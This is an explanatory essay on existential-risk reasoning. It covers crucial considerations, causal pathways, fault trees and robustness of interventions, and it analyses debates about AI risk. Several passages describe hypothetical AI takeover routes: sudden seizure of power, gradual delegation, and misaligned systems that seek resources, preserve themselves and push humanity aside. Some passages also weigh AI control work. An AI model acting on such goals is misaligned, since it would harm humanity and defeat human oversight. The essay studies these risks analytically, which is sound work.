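# Crucial Considerations and Causal Pathways in Existential-Risk Reasoning

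## What crucial considerations and causal pathways are

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term prospects. People would survive some of these catastrophes, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers or a lasting tyranny that prevents nearly everything worth hoping for. Existential risk is the risk of such a catastrophe. People who try to reduce it reason partly through broad arguments about where effort should go, and an argument that could overturn a whole plan is called a crucial consideration. They also reason, usually less, about the sequence of events that would lead to a catastrophe, which is called a causal pathway.

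In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a talk at an Oxford conference on effective altruism (the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) described existential risk as the risk of losing humanity's potential. Humanity might die out, or it might spread through space and then fail to put the resources it reached to good use. Bostrom's slides plot harms by scope and severity. A fatal car crash is crushing for one person, and a short-lived global tyranny is crushing for everyone alive at the time. An existential catastrophe is also crushing, and it affects every generation that would have come later.

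### Crucial considerations and deliberation ladders

Bostrom explained the idea with a hiker who has a map, a compass and a heavy load of water, and is working out how much water she can pour away and still reach her destination. Ordinary considerations like this each improve her plan a little. Then she notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose. The needle may now point anywhere, so her readings are useless, and she can decide how much water to carry later.

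The loose magnet is a crucial consideration, meaning that taking it into account would overturn the conclusions people would otherwise reach about how to direct their efforts. *Crucial consideration*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, traces the concept to an article that Bostrom published in 2007. In the 2014 talk he also gave a looser definition, which covers any idea or argument that might plausibly reveal the need for "a major change of direction or priority". He offered a more exact version for utilitarians, who judge actions by the total welfare they produce. In that version, a crucial consideration radically changes the expected value of pursuing some high-level subgoal. Expected value is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. For example, a charity that expected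 a project to save 100 lives has found a crucial consideration if it learns that the project will probably cause 100 deaths, but not if it merely lowers its estimate to 90 lives saved. Bostrom pointed out that the exact version holds the standard of value fixed, so it leaves out any argument against utilitarianism. Such an argument could overturn a utilitarian's plans more thoroughly than any fact about the world.

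For existential risk, the subgoal is easy to state but hard to break down. Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Following it means choosing the available action *a* with the lowest P(existential catastrophe | *a*), the probability of catastrophe given that action. He called this a very high-level objective that still needs breaking down. In 2014, for example, he guessed that faster computer hardware would not be good, though most people would say it would, because cheap computing power would probably bring powerful AI sooner and let people build it with less understanding of it. He put a question mark over whether economic growth is good.

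Bostrom used the term "crucial consideration component" for an idea that does not overturn anything on its own but has a substantial probability of playing a central part in some still unidentified argument that does. The sentience of insects may be an example; he listed it among areas where undiscovered considerations or components might lie. Insects are so numerous that, if they can feel, the effects of human policies on them might outweigh the effects on people. To choose a policy on this basis, one would also have to know whether insect lives are good or bad on balance, and which policies lead to more of them.

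When crucial considerations about the same subgoal keep arriving and keep pointing in opposite directions, the result is what Bostrom called a deliberation ladder. One of his examples asks whether to support more funding for nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. Parts of it go back to Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*. In condensed form it runs:

1. Nanotechnology could bring great benefits in medicine, manufacturing and clean energy, so fund it.
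2. It could also yield new weapons of mass destruction that threaten humanity's existence, so do not fund it.
3. If the technology is possible, someone will almost certainly develop it. When responsible people hold back, irresponsible people get there instead, so fund it.
4. The responsible people are already ahead. More money would only bring the danger sooner and leave less time to prepare, so do not add funding.
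5. Hardly anyone is preparing, and serious preparation will begin only once a massive project is under way. A project that starts early starts from a lower base and takes longer, which leaves more time for preparation, so push as hard as possible.
6. Superintelligent machines or ubiquitous surveillance, if they came first, might remove the danger from nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do nothing to remove theirs. The better order is to have nanotechnology last, so oppose the funding.
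7. Opposition would make enemies among the scientists whose help a small group needs in order to get safeguards adopted, so do not oppose it.

Bostrom left the next step blank. He saw no clear reason to think the reasoning had reached its limit, and he asked how much confidence anyone should place in their current conclusion. It cannot be very much, at least when each of the last few steps has reversed the one before.

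Bostrom suggested several reasons why such ladders turn up in this kind of work. Billions of people have tried to have a healthy family and a decent career and have had plenty of feedback on what works, but someone who cares about all welfare over billions of years is mostly concerned with things no one has experienced. That goal may also be hard to make sense of, for instance if the universe is infinite. Bostrom also thought that humanity might be near a turning point in history, close enough to make out some of its features, and that thinkers had recently acquired new conceptual tools and were still making discoveries with them. For existential risk, the lack of feedback seems the most important of these reasons, since no one can observe human extinction and learn from it.

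Each rung of the nanotechnology ladder condenses a long series of events into a sentence. The claim that serious preparation begins only after a massive project starts depends on who would notice the danger, when, and what they would then do. The weapons rung leaves out who builds the weapons, how they come to be used, and why nobody stops them. Bostrom did not need those details because he meant the ladder as an illustration, but anyone hoping to prevent the catastrophe would need them.

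### Causal pathways

A causal pathway is a sequence of events from a starting failure to a catastrophe, including the safeguards that fail along the way. Cholera is a simple example. The textbook chapter *Causal mechanisms* recounts how the physician John Snow showed in 1854 that cholera was infectious and that cleaning up the water supply could prevent it. His evidence came from a large area of London where two companies sold water. The death rate was between eight and nine times as high in households that got contaminated water from the Southwark and Vauxhall company as in those that got relatively pure water from the Lambeth company.

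Imagine the disease in an isolated town with a single river. The starting event occurs when waste from infected people reaches the point where the waterworks draws its water. Pipes then spread the infection to houses far from the first patients, and waste from the newly ill goes back into the river. A barrier is anything that can keep a pathway from continuing, and this pathway has several. The waterworks could filter the water or move its intake upstream. A doctor could work out that the water carries the disease, and the town council could act on the warning. Suppose, however, that the waterworks has put off buying filters, the doctor blames bad air, and the council does not want the expense. The last barrier is recovery, but so many workers fall ill that nobody is left to run the waterworks or bring in the harvest. The survivors leave, and the town stays empty.

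London recovered from its cholera, so the end of the story is invented, but it is the part that matters most for existential risk. Many sequences of events could kill large numbers of people, but far fewer would also prevent the survivors, wherever they are, from ever rebuilding. When a town is emptied, its neighbours carry on, but humanity has no neighbours. A pathway to existential catastrophe is therefore incomplete until it explains why recovery fails everywhere.

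Engineers draw sequences like this one as event trees and fault trees, diagrams of how one failure leads to another or combines with it. The broad claim that crowded towns are at risk of epidemics is true and gives the council a reason to worry, but the council can tell what to fix only from the pathway, which includes the link through the water intake.

The town's pathway is also prosaic, meaning that it consists of ordinary failures. It involves no malice or new technology. Typical links in a prosaic pathway include misconfigured equipment, dependence on a single supplier, haste and poor coordination between offices. The term describes only the links, so a prosaic pathway can still end in an enormous disaster. Such pathways are easy to overlook partly because people tend to look for a cause as large as the disaster.

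No list of pathways is complete, and the usual way to acknowledge this is to add a catch-all category for every possibility the list leaves out. Bostrom did this in a 2014 slide of ten possibly hazardous future technologies. Six are named (machine intelligence, synthetic biology, molecular nanotechnology, technologies that enable totalitarianism, human modification and geoengineering), and the other four are each listed as "Unknown". If the named possibilities exclude one another, their probabilities and that of the catch-all must add up to one, which makes the list formally complete. But the catch-all doesn't specify a starting event, a means of spread or any barriers, so nobody can say what would prevent the possibilities it covers.

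The catch-all includes unidentified pathways through known hazards, as well as exotic dangers that no one has thought of yet. For example, Bostrom's slide lists "synthetic biology", but that heading may cover any number of routes to disaster that nobody has written down. Most of the pathways through a well-known hazard can therefore still be in the catch-all.

### The gap between the two

The two ideas came together in a short comment exchange under Wei Dai's (2025) post *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. The post divided unsolved AI safety problems by who can understand them. Legible problems are those that company leaders and policymakers can recognise, and Dai assumed that they are unlikely to allow the deployment of an AI while such a problem remains open. Illegible problems are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders and policymakers may well deploy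 the AI without solving them. Dai therefore argued that solving legible problems can do harm, because it removes a reason to delay deployment and leaves less time to work on the illegible ones. He thought that making an illegible problem legible would be almost as good as solving it.

Dai's argument is a candidate crucial consideration in Bostrom's sense, because someone who had assumed that all work on AI safety helps would have to reconsider, and might have to change jobs. The argument depends on the causal claim that leaders hold back from deployment while they can see an open problem, which several commenters doubted. One of them pointed out that the Pentagon had announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". If visible problems do not delay deployment, solving them does not speed it up,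 and Dai's argument is much weaker.

Dai was struck that, as far as he could tell, nobody had written down this simple strategic argument in the two or three decades that people had seriously discussed existential risk from AI. Another commenter replied that a 2023 talk by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris already contained the core of it, which would make the oversight less striking. In the comments, Dai asked which other crucial considerations, perhaps slightly more complex or less obvious, people were still missing.

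Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent large-scale suffering, agreed that the question was very important. He had argued in a series of essays that anyone who properly allows for missing crucial considerations should consider themselves clueless about whether efforts to reduce AI risk do good or harm. He added a footnote to "missing crucial considerations" saying that high-level considerations were not the only thing missing: "Also relatively prosaic causal pathways we haven't thought of in detail". Dai replied that he agreed with the direction of DiGiovanni's conclusions but not fully with the conclusions, and suggested stopping AI development while people looked for what they had missed.

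The cholera pathway starts from a failure, whereas the pathways DiGiovanni had in mind start from people's actions, including well-meant ones. The two kinds overlap when an action adds a link to some route to catastrophe or removes a barrier. In an example from Bostrom's talk, a secretary in Oxford's computer science department sets up a mailing list so that nobody has to type in addresses one by one. This makes everyone's work a little easier and the department's research a little faster, and the main effect on the world may be that powerful AI arrives slightly earlier, perhaps before anyone is ready for it. Each step is mundane, and hardly anyone setting up a mailing list would think to trace where it leads.

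DiGiovanni made a stronger claim when a reader of his essays asked how crucial considerations relate to unawareness, the state of not having conceived of some relevant possibilities or of conceiving of them only coarsely. He replied that crucial considerations are one important class of things that people may be unaware of, but that someone who had worked out all of them could still have no idea, or only a vague one, of many pathways that lead on from their actions. "These pathways could collectively dominate our impact," he wrote. Although a crucial consideration is by definition weighty enough to overturn a conclusion by itself, many pathways that are each too slight to change anyone's mind could together outweigh all the effects a person had foreseen. If so, someone could have all the high-level arguments about existential risk correct and still be wrong about which actions reduce it.

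## What a high-level argument settles and what it leaves open

A high-level argument concerns a broad class of outcomes and does not specify the events that lead to them. One such argument is that people live closer together and travel faster than they used to, so a new infection can reach more of them before anyone responds, and a bad enough infection could end civilisation. Someone who accepts this has learned that pandemics matter and that a terrible one is possible, but not whether to expect it in five years or five hundred. They also don't know what to watch for, because sick poultry would be an early sign of a virus that jumps from farm animals but not of one that escaped from a laboratory. And they cannot choose a countermeasure, just as the council in the cholera example could not tell what to fix until it knew about the water intake.

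A familiar argument about AI is that companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at nearly everything, and that such a system, if its goals conflicted with human ones, could take control from people and keep it. This leaves open how the loss of control would happen. A system might break out of a company's computers and seize power within a week, or institutions might hand over one decision after another for decades, until nobody can take them back. So a person could accept the argument and still choose a measure that makes the loss of control more likely.

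### Outcome robustness and implementation robustness

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, described two conditions that a measure should meet, using a framework he credits to Anni Leskelä. Both refer to a target variable, meaning what the measure is supposed to change, such as the probability that AI disempowers humanity.

- **Outcome robustness:** changing the target variable in the chosen direction would do more good than harm overall.
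- **Implementation robustness:** the measure would change the target variable in that direction, and would not change other things so much for the worse that the harm outweighs the benefit.

Suppose a town wants fewer deaths on a dangerous road. Fewer deaths would be good, so the aim is outcome-robust. The town widens the road, but drivers speed up and more of them die. Or the road gets safer, but it attracts traffic that runs past a school in the next village and kills more people there than the town has saved. In both cases the implementation failed, and the council could not have foreseen this from an argument about the value of human life.

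"Robust" is used here as DiGiovanni defines it in a shorter note, *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness*. A measure is robust to the extent that the case for it does not depend on factors that are unusually hard to estimate. The most notable of these factors may be undiscovered crucial considerations about how the measure could backfire.

His examples of implementation failure come from AI safety. Safety work might make AI companies complacent and so raise the risk that AI disempowers people. It might also lower that risk but make another catastrophe more likely, such as a war between great powers fought with new weapons of mass destruction. His example of outcome failure is about who colonises space. He thinks it is unclear whether humans doing so would be better than misaligned AI doing so, given how many ways each future could turn out and how each might deal with alien civilisations.

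DiGiovanni put numbers on both kinds of failure for AI control, which is work on keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they try to. He sorted futures into four groups, according to whether rogue AI, relatively benevolent humans or relatively malevolent humans fix the values of a civilisation that then spreads into space, with everything else in a catch-all. The net effect of the work is

net effect = Σ Δp(X) × V(X),

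where Δp(X) is the change in the probability of future X, V(X) is its value, and the sum runs over all four futures.

In one of his cases, control work makes the rogue-AI future 2 percentage points less likely. Of those 2 points, 1 goes to the benevolent human future, 0.9 to the catch-all and 0.1 to the malevolent human future. The rogue future has a value of 0.7, the malevolent one −0.2 and the catch-all zero. The net effect is +0.0058 if the benevolent future has a value of 2.0, but −0.0122 if its value is only 0.2. Both calculations use the same changes in probability, so this is a failure of outcome robustness.

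In another case, the values stay fixed and the probabilities differ. Control work lowers the chance of the rogue future by 0.2 percentage points. If all of that probability goes to the benevolent human future, worth 0.6, the net effect is +0.0010. If 0.16 of the 0.2 points go instead to a catch-all worth −0.2, the net effect is −0.0003. Someone who measured only the fall in rogue-AI risk would count both versions as equally successful.

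DiGiovanni said that he had made up his numbers, and that their arbitrariness was the point because nobody has grounds for narrower estimates. The cases show that the expected value of control work can be positive or negative within ranges he finds reasonable. They don't show that control work does harm, and someone who knew in detail how companies respond to such work might be able to narrow the ranges. DiGiovanni doubts that anyone could narrow them enough, so he represents the value of a measure by a range of expected values instead of a single number. *Cluelessness*, a summary of the debate, mentions opposing arguments by Shulman, Adelstein and Carlsmith that mainstream work on existential risk can be justified without arbitrary guesses about unknown considerations, but adds that the case needs to be spelled out much more carefully.

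For people who care mainly about humanity, avoiding an existential catastrophe is good more or less by definition, so outcome robustness may seem guaranteed. DiGiovanni questions this under an impartial standard that counts all welfare anywhere, including that of aliens and AI systems. On that standard, how bad an AI takeover would be is an open question. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, a dialogue among passengers on an imaginary train, raises this doubt at an early stop. At every later stop, the passengers take it for granted that human extinction is bad and argue only about implementation robustness. That is the more useful question for most people who work on these risks, because they already agree about what they want to prevent.

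### A measure that halves one risk and raises the total

An invented example shows how a measure can fail even when everyone agrees on the aim. Suppose humanity could permanently lose control to AI in two mutually exclusive ways. An AI system could seize power suddenly, with a probability of 4%, or people could gradually delegate so much to AI that they can no longer take back control, with a probability of 3%. The total risk is then 7%.

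A government now requires every advanced AI system to pass a strict safety inspection. Inspectors catch many of the systems that might have seized power, and the probability of sudden seizure falls to 2%. But the inspections also reassure hospitals, courts and ministries that had kept human staff in charge as a precaution. They decide they no longer need to, and the probability of irreversible delegation rises to 6%.

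| Route to loss of control | Before inspections | After inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden seizure | 4% | 2% |
| Gradual delegation | 3% | 6% |
| Total | 7% | 8% |

The high-level argument is as good as it was before. Losing control is still possible and would still be a catastrophe, and reducing its probability is still worth a great deal. The aim is outcome-robust, but the government has made the catastrophe more likely.

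The inspections halved the risk of sudden seizure but, as a side effect, raised the overall risk of loss of control. Whether they failed therefore depends on which risk they were meant to reduce. An agency charged with preventing sudden seizures could report excellent results every year while the overall risk grew. The overall risk is the better target, but it is harder to measure, and agencies tend to track what they can measure.

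The inspections would reduce the total risk only if they raised the risk from delegation by less than 2 points. Whether they would depends on particular links in the pathway, such as who decides to remove human staff and how much a certificate influences them. Understanding these links might also help improve the policy. If the government also required hospitals and ministries to keep enough trained people to operate without AI, and this held the risk from delegation at 3%, the total would fall to 5%.

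The numbers are made up, and another set would have made the inspections look very good. The high-level argument would have been equally good with either set, so the government cannot use it to determine which set describes its situation.

### Where people part ways about existential risk from AI

In public debate, people disagree a lot about how events would unfold, but mostly in general terms. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) studies what guests said about the risks of AI on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a long-form interview show popular with AI researchers and executives. The first version, from December 2025, used transcripts of 463 episodes up to April 2025.

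Large language models did most of the analysis. Two models independently summarised each speaker's views and broke them down into chains of premises leading to a conclusion, and a third model compared and combined their answers. The models sorted premises into five types. Factual premises are claims about how things are, and forecasts are claims about how they will be, neither giving a cause. Causal premises are claims that one thing brings about another. Definitional premises fix the meaning of a word, and evaluative premises are judgments that something is good or bad. The models then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones on the same topic and looked for the root of each disagreement, the earliest clash that did not depend on another.

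The September 2026 revision of the existential-risk analysis covers 7,477 such pairs. Optimists and pessimists disagreed mostly about what causes what and what will happen. The root of the disagreement was a causal claim in 40.1% of pairs, a forecast in 25.7%, a factual claim in 19.0%, an evaluative claim in 11.1% and a definition in about 4%. Factual premises made up nearly two-fifths of the material in these arguments, so they were the root only about half as often as their share would suggest.

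The finer percentages are less trustworthy because the shares for evaluative premises and definitions changed a great deal between versions. In the first version, evaluative premises were the root in only 1.2% of pairs on existential risk, and definitions in 17.3%. The combined share for causal premises and forecasts looks fairly stable, at 64% in the first version and 66% in the revised one.

The revised version also catalogues 143 mechanisms, each a short series of causal steps that speakers gave for their conclusions. They cover three debates. Only 70 concern existential risk, 38 of them optimistic and 32 pessimistic. Another 38 concern jobs, and 35 concern relationships. Truong and colleagues grouped the mechanisms for existential risk under five questions:

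- How quickly can decisive AI capability emerge?
- Can people engineer an AI's motivation, and keep it aligned and under control?
- Does the danger come from people who misuse AI or from AI acting on its own?
- Would advanced AI protect humanity or succeed it?
- Is precaution premature or overdue?

The most common pessimistic mechanism, which appeared in 14 chains from 12 speakers, starts with AI systems that become vastly more capable and pursue goals at odds with human welfare. The systems then seek resources and try to preserve themselves. Most possible goals have no place for humans, so the systems push humanity aside. This is a causal story, but it is still a high-level argument because it leaves out dates, warning signs, and how any particular safeguard fails.

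One speaker described a mechanism that is closer to a causal pathway, in which people rely on AI too much and gradually forget how to maintain civilisation. The loss becomes irreversible once they have no reason to learn the critical skills. Each step is ordinary, and the last partly explains why nobody recovers. One could also measure the loss of skills as it happened, for instance by testing whether engineers can still run a power grid without AI.

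The pessimists' fears do not all call for the same remedy. Seven speakers feared that a few states or companies would control powerful AI and use it to dominate everyone else. Another feared that developers would release advanced systems openly before anyone had learned to control them. A rule against open release would address the second fear but could worsen the first by leaving the systems in fewer hands. As in the invented example, two people could agree that AI threatens humanity's future and still vote differently on that rule.

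One comparison in the first version pairs Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who considers the extinction scenarios implausible, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks catastrophe likely. The models extracted 12 premises from LeCun's interview and 31 from Yampolskiy's. They traced the disagreement to a conflict between LeCun's claim that people can control AI's behaviour through design and Yampolskiy's claim that controlling superintelligence is fundamentally impossible. The models classified this conflict as factual, although neither claim can be checked by looking it up.

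More detail might make the dispute easier to settle. LeCun pointed out that jet engines became safe through decades of small improvements, while Yampolskiy held that one failure of a superintelligent system could be irreversible. Engineers improve engines partly by studying failures, which requires that some failures are visible and that people survive them. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether the early failures of advanced AI would be small enough to learn from and similar enough to the later ones. That question is still hard, but people can gather evidence on it. Truong and colleagues made a similar distinction in the first version of their paper. They thought that experiments or simulations could directly address whether regulation works or whether a catastrophe would be manageable, but that evidence could do little to settle whether the danger is inherent in advanced AI.

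The study covers what people said on one podcast. Most of the guests were not answering each other, and language models matched their statements afterwards. Interviews also encourage broad statements, and summaries drop detail, so a speaker who has worked out a pathway carefully could easily appear in the catalogue with only a slogan. The catalogue is therefore better evidence about public debate than about what researchers know.

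### Predicting the winner of a chess game

The best defence of abstract argument is that one can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates this with Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any person. Someone playing against Stockfish can easily predict that it will win, but can't predict its moves, since that would take a player at least as good as Stockfish. The page argues that the same is true of AI that acts in the real world. As a system gets smarter, its actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that it will reach its goal.

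A high-level argument is a good reply to a sceptic who refuses to worry until someone describes exactly how AI would defeat humanity. Nobody could tell a chess beginner the exact moves Stockfish would use to beat him, but he would still lose. Finding a flaw in one proposed sequence of moves would not help him, because Stockfish has many other ways to win. Similarly, any particular AI takeover scenario is probably wrong in its details, but showing this does little to lower the total risk if the system can choose another route.

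Chess players can even put a number on the prediction. In the Elo system, which rates players by their results, a player whose rating is D points higher than an opponent's has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the EA Forum, gives a rating of about 3,500 for AlphaZero, another chess program that plays far better than people, and about 2,500 for a grandmaster. With a gap of 1,000 points, AlphaZero should score about 99.7%.

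But the formula assumes that both sides start with the same pieces. The post cites an estimate that a pawn is worth about 200 rating points, and puts AlphaZero without its queen at a rating of about 1,500. That is 1,000 points below the grandmaster, who should then score 99.7%. This probably overstates the grandmaster's chances, because chess programs since trained specifically to play with missing pieces do better against people than this calculation implies. The exact handicap is therefore uncertain, but even a perfect player loses from a bad enough position.

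Whether humanity would start with the extra queen depends on the pathway. People now own the computers that AI runs on, as well as the factories, power stations and armies. A system that had to take all of these by force would begin at an enormous disadvantage. If people had already put AI in charge of them because it was cheaper, it would begin with most of the pieces. We cannot tell from the comparison with chess which of these to expect, and the prediction depends heavily on it.

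The chess argument also doesn't establish that an AI would be our opponent. Stockfish's goal is to beat its opponent because programmers designed it that way. A very capable AI would be good at reaching its goals, but we need a separate argument that those goals would conflict with ours. Chess also has fixed rules and a long record of games from which to calculate ratings. We have no such record of contests between humanity and a much more intelligent opponent, so we can't calculate a figure like 99.7% for them.

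Knowing who will win also does little to help the weaker player survive. Stockfish is known to misjudge some fortresses, positions in which the losing side can arrange its pieces so that the stronger side never breaks through. *Generalisation isn't actually that important*, a LessWrong post, used such weaknesses to argue that Stockfish does not understand chess better than people in every respect. One commenter thought programmers could fix the problem fairly easily, so it may not last. But a player who knew about fortresses might occasionally save a draw, and would have learned about them by studying positions rather than by comparing ratings.

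The chess argument supports some conclusions about policy. If a much stronger opponent with conflicting goals would find a way around any single obstacle, measures that block one route are worth less than they seem, and measures that prevent the mismatch altogether, such as not building the system, are worth more. The argument is weaker for the gradual delegation in the invented example, where people could lose control without any AI trying to take it from them. Even a decision not to build the system needs a causal pathway to lower risk. A ban in one country might reduce the risk by slowing the whole field down, or it might fail to reduce it by moving the work to a country with fewer safeguards, and the chess argument is equally sound either way.

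## How a pathway to catastrophe is built step by step

To judge whether a ban or a safety inspection would lower the risk of catastrophe, one has to write down the events that it should interrupt. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set out a general sequence for AI, and with small changes it fits other hazards too. In plain words, its parts are:

1. a starting event, such as a fault, an attack or a reckless decision
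2. real-world effects, when the trouble leaves the computer or the laboratory
3. spread to other places or other services
4. failed intervention, when the people who try to stop it act too late or lack the means
5. civilisation-scale damage
6. failed recovery
7. a permanent outcome, such as extinction

A catastrophe need not go through all of these steps in order. Some can happen together, and a permanent outcome can occur while the damage is still being done. For example, a large enough asteroid would cause worldwide damage almost at once, with hardly any spread stage.

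Each step in the pathway needs its own evidence. Suppose testers find that an AI model gives dangerous advice about running a chemical plant. This is good evidence that an accident could start, but not that operators would follow the advice, that the plant's alarms would fail, or that a leak could hurt anyone outside the surrounding area. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against treating evidence of serious harm, or an AI's brilliant performance on an intellectual task, as evidence of a complete pathway to extinction.

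Evidence also tends to become scarcer in the later steps of a pathway. Small failures are common and leave records, but nobody has ever observed the last steps. An argument can therefore have hundreds of documented incidents supporting its first steps and only one person's intuition supporting its last, which makes the whole argument about as strong as that intuition.

### A failure at a computing service

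Suppose that hospitals, banks, electricity grid operators and freight firms in many countries all rent their computing from one company. One night an engineer there installs a routine update with a wrong setting, and all the company's data centres stop. Doctors can't open patient records and shops can't take card payments. Freight firms can't direct their lorries or pay for diesel, so fuel deliveries stop, and a few days later the hospitals' backup generators run out of fuel.

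The hospitals and the banks failed at the same moment because they shared a weakness. Sienicki and Sienicki call this common-mode failure. The generators failed because the lorries had failed, which is propagation. The two mechanisms can occur together, but simultaneous failures don't prove that one caused another. The mechanisms also need different remedies. If the hospitals and the banks used different suppliers, a single bad update could not stop both. A hospital would need a bigger tank to survive the loss of its fuel deliveries.

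The company's engineers try to undo the update, but their login system runs on the service, so they are locked out. The grid operators' staff who could balance supply and demand by telephone have retired. Ministries try to ration fuel but can't reach the depots. The outage lasts for months, and shortages of power, food and medicine kill many people in many countries.

| Part of the pathway | In the example | Evidence that would bear on it |
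|---|---|---|
| Starting event | A wrong setting stops every data centre | Records of earlier outages |
| Real-world effects | Hospitals, banks and grid operators lose their software | Surveys of who uses the service, and for what |
| Spread | Fuel deliveries stop and generators run dry | Supply contracts, and how long stocks last |
| Failed intervention | Engineers are locked out and nobody can run the grid by hand | Drills without the service |
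| Civilisation-scale damage | Long shortages in many countries | The history of long blackouts, sieges and famines |
| Failed recovery | Survivors can't restart industry | Studies of what a restart would require |
| Permanent outcome | Nobody ever rebuilds | A reason why rebuilding stays impossible |

A government could investigate the first four rows with surveys and drills. The last row is much harder to investigate. Farmers who never used the service would still have their land and tools, and engineers would still have their books. A failure to recover within ten years would not show that society never will, since it might recover after fifty. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that any claim of permanence needs a reason why recovery stays out of reach.

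The example leads to a terrible disaster but lacks the final steps to an existential catastrophe. Someone might supply them by showing, for instance, that the weakened survivors could not withstand the next pandemic. The earlier steps are all ordinary, and most would have looked like sensible savings at the time.

### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts from one event and works forward. At each barrier it splits into two branches, one on which the barrier holds and one on which it fails. A small tree for the computing service could ask four questions in turn:

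1. Can the company undo the update within a day?
2. If not, can the hospitals, banks and grid operators work by hand?
3. If not, can governments keep food, fuel and water moving until the service returns?
4. If not, can the survivors rebuild?

The tree has four yes-or-no questions but only five endings, rather than 16, because a single yes ends the sequence. The endings are a bad day, a slow and expensive few weeks, a national emergency in many countries, a collapse followed by recovery, and a collapse without recovery. Each question marks a place where somebody could measure something or strengthen a barrier, and an analyst can attach a probability to each branch.

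An event tree covers only what follows from its starting event. A tree that begins with a bad update, for example, leaves out the possibility that a long power cut stops the data centres. A fault tree avoids this by working backward from an outcome, which engineers call the top event, to the combinations of failures that would be enough to cause it. It joins these failures with AND gates, which require every failure below them to happen, and OR gates, which require at least one.

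Take as the top event that essential services stay down until stocks run out. For this to happen, three things must be true at once, so they meet at an AND gate. Each of them can come about in two ways, through an OR gate:

- The service is down because of a bad update (U) or a long power cut (P).
- Its customers can't work by hand because they have no trained staff (S) or no paper records (R).
- The company can't restart the service because its engineers are locked out (L) or because of a long power cut (P).

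In symbols,

top event = (U or P) and (S or R) and (L or P).

This looks reassuring, since three barriers have to fail. But the power cut appears twice, and the expression simplifies to

top event = (P and S) or (P and R) or (U and L and S) or (U and L and R).

Engineers call each bracket a minimal cut set, a group of failures just sufficient to cause the top event. In the story above, that set was U, L and S. A bad update causes the top event only if two more failures occur, but a long power cut requires only one more, because it both stops the service and prevents the restart. The power cut is a common cause, a single event that makes several barriers fail together, and simply counting the barriers would not reveal it.

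The tree also helps in choosing repairs. Dealing with one input is enough at an AND gate, but an OR gate requires dealing with all of them. Printing paper records would therefore achieve little on its own, because the customers would still have no trained staff. If the company bought generators that could run its data centres through a long power cut, P would drop out, and every remaining route to the top event would need three failures.

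Both kinds of tree have trouble with loops. The grid needs the computing service to balance supply, and the service needs the grid for electricity, so each can keep the other down. A basic tree runs in one direction and can represent this only with a workaround, such as dividing the outage into successive days. Both kinds also leave out any failure that their author did not think of.

### Steps that a catastrophe can skip

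Michael Aird drew a set of causal diagrams, mainly about dangerous technologies, for Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on existential risk. He started with the claim that bioengineering could lead to extinction. He thought this pathway was too short to be useful, because creating a dangerous pathogen does not automatically cause a pandemic and a pandemic does not necessarily cause extinction, so he added steps in between. In the longer version, researchers develop hazardous information, meaning true information that could help someone do harm. The information spreads, someone uses it, harm follows, civilisation collapses, and the collapse becomes an existential catastrophe.

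Aird then added arrows that bypass some of the steps:

- Military scientists might release a pathogen that they had developed themselves, so the information would never need to spread.
- A pathogen might escape from a laboratory by accident, and then nobody would need to use it deliberately either.
- A physics experiment might go so badly wrong that it made the Earth uninhabitable, with no separate period of collapse. Aird chose this case as an illustration and did not consider it especially likely.

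A measure protects only against pathways that pass through the step it addresses. Persuading journals not to print dangerous findings does nothing to prevent a laboratory leak. Seed banks would help people farm again after a collapse, but they would be useless if the first disaster killed everyone. Someone who knew only the longest version of the pathway might therefore rely on measures that don't work against a shorter one. Aird worried that overlooking the shorter versions could distort risk estimates as well as plans.

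He also distinguished prevention from mitigation, which limits the harm once it has begun, and from improving the odds of recovery. Some measures serve more than one of these purposes. A well-stocked refuge, for example, could keep part of civilisation running through a disaster and help the survivors rebuild afterwards.

Aird did not design the diagrams to show slow catastrophes, feedback or interactions between risks, though he thought people might adapt the diagrams. His example of feedback was a disaster that does not end civilisation but makes people more careful about later research. An arrow for that effect would have to run backward.

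### Three permanent outcomes and two ways of reaching them

A pathway also has to end somewhere definite, because the evidence it needs depends on the ending. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three endpoints:

- Human extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains.
- Irreversible civilisational collapse means that people may survive but permanently lose the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation.
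- Permanent human disempowerment means that humanity loses meaningful influence over where civilisation is going, along with any realistic way of getting it back. People might stay healthy and rich.

Extinction, irreversible collapse and disempowerment can overlap, but each needs a separate argument. To show that a disaster would cause extinction, one must explain why even people on remote islands would die out. To show that a collapse would be irreversible, one must explain why the survivors' descendants would never build another city. To show that people would be permanently disempowered, one must explain why they could not take their decisions back, for example by passing a law or replacing the system.

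Disempowerment may also come about without any disaster, as in the earlier example of gradual delegation. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore divide the total probability in two. Let E be the event that at least one of the three endpoints occurs, and let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C),

where Q is the probability that humanity avoids all three endpoints if C happens. The formula follows from the basic rules of probability and doesn't assume that anything is independent of anything else.

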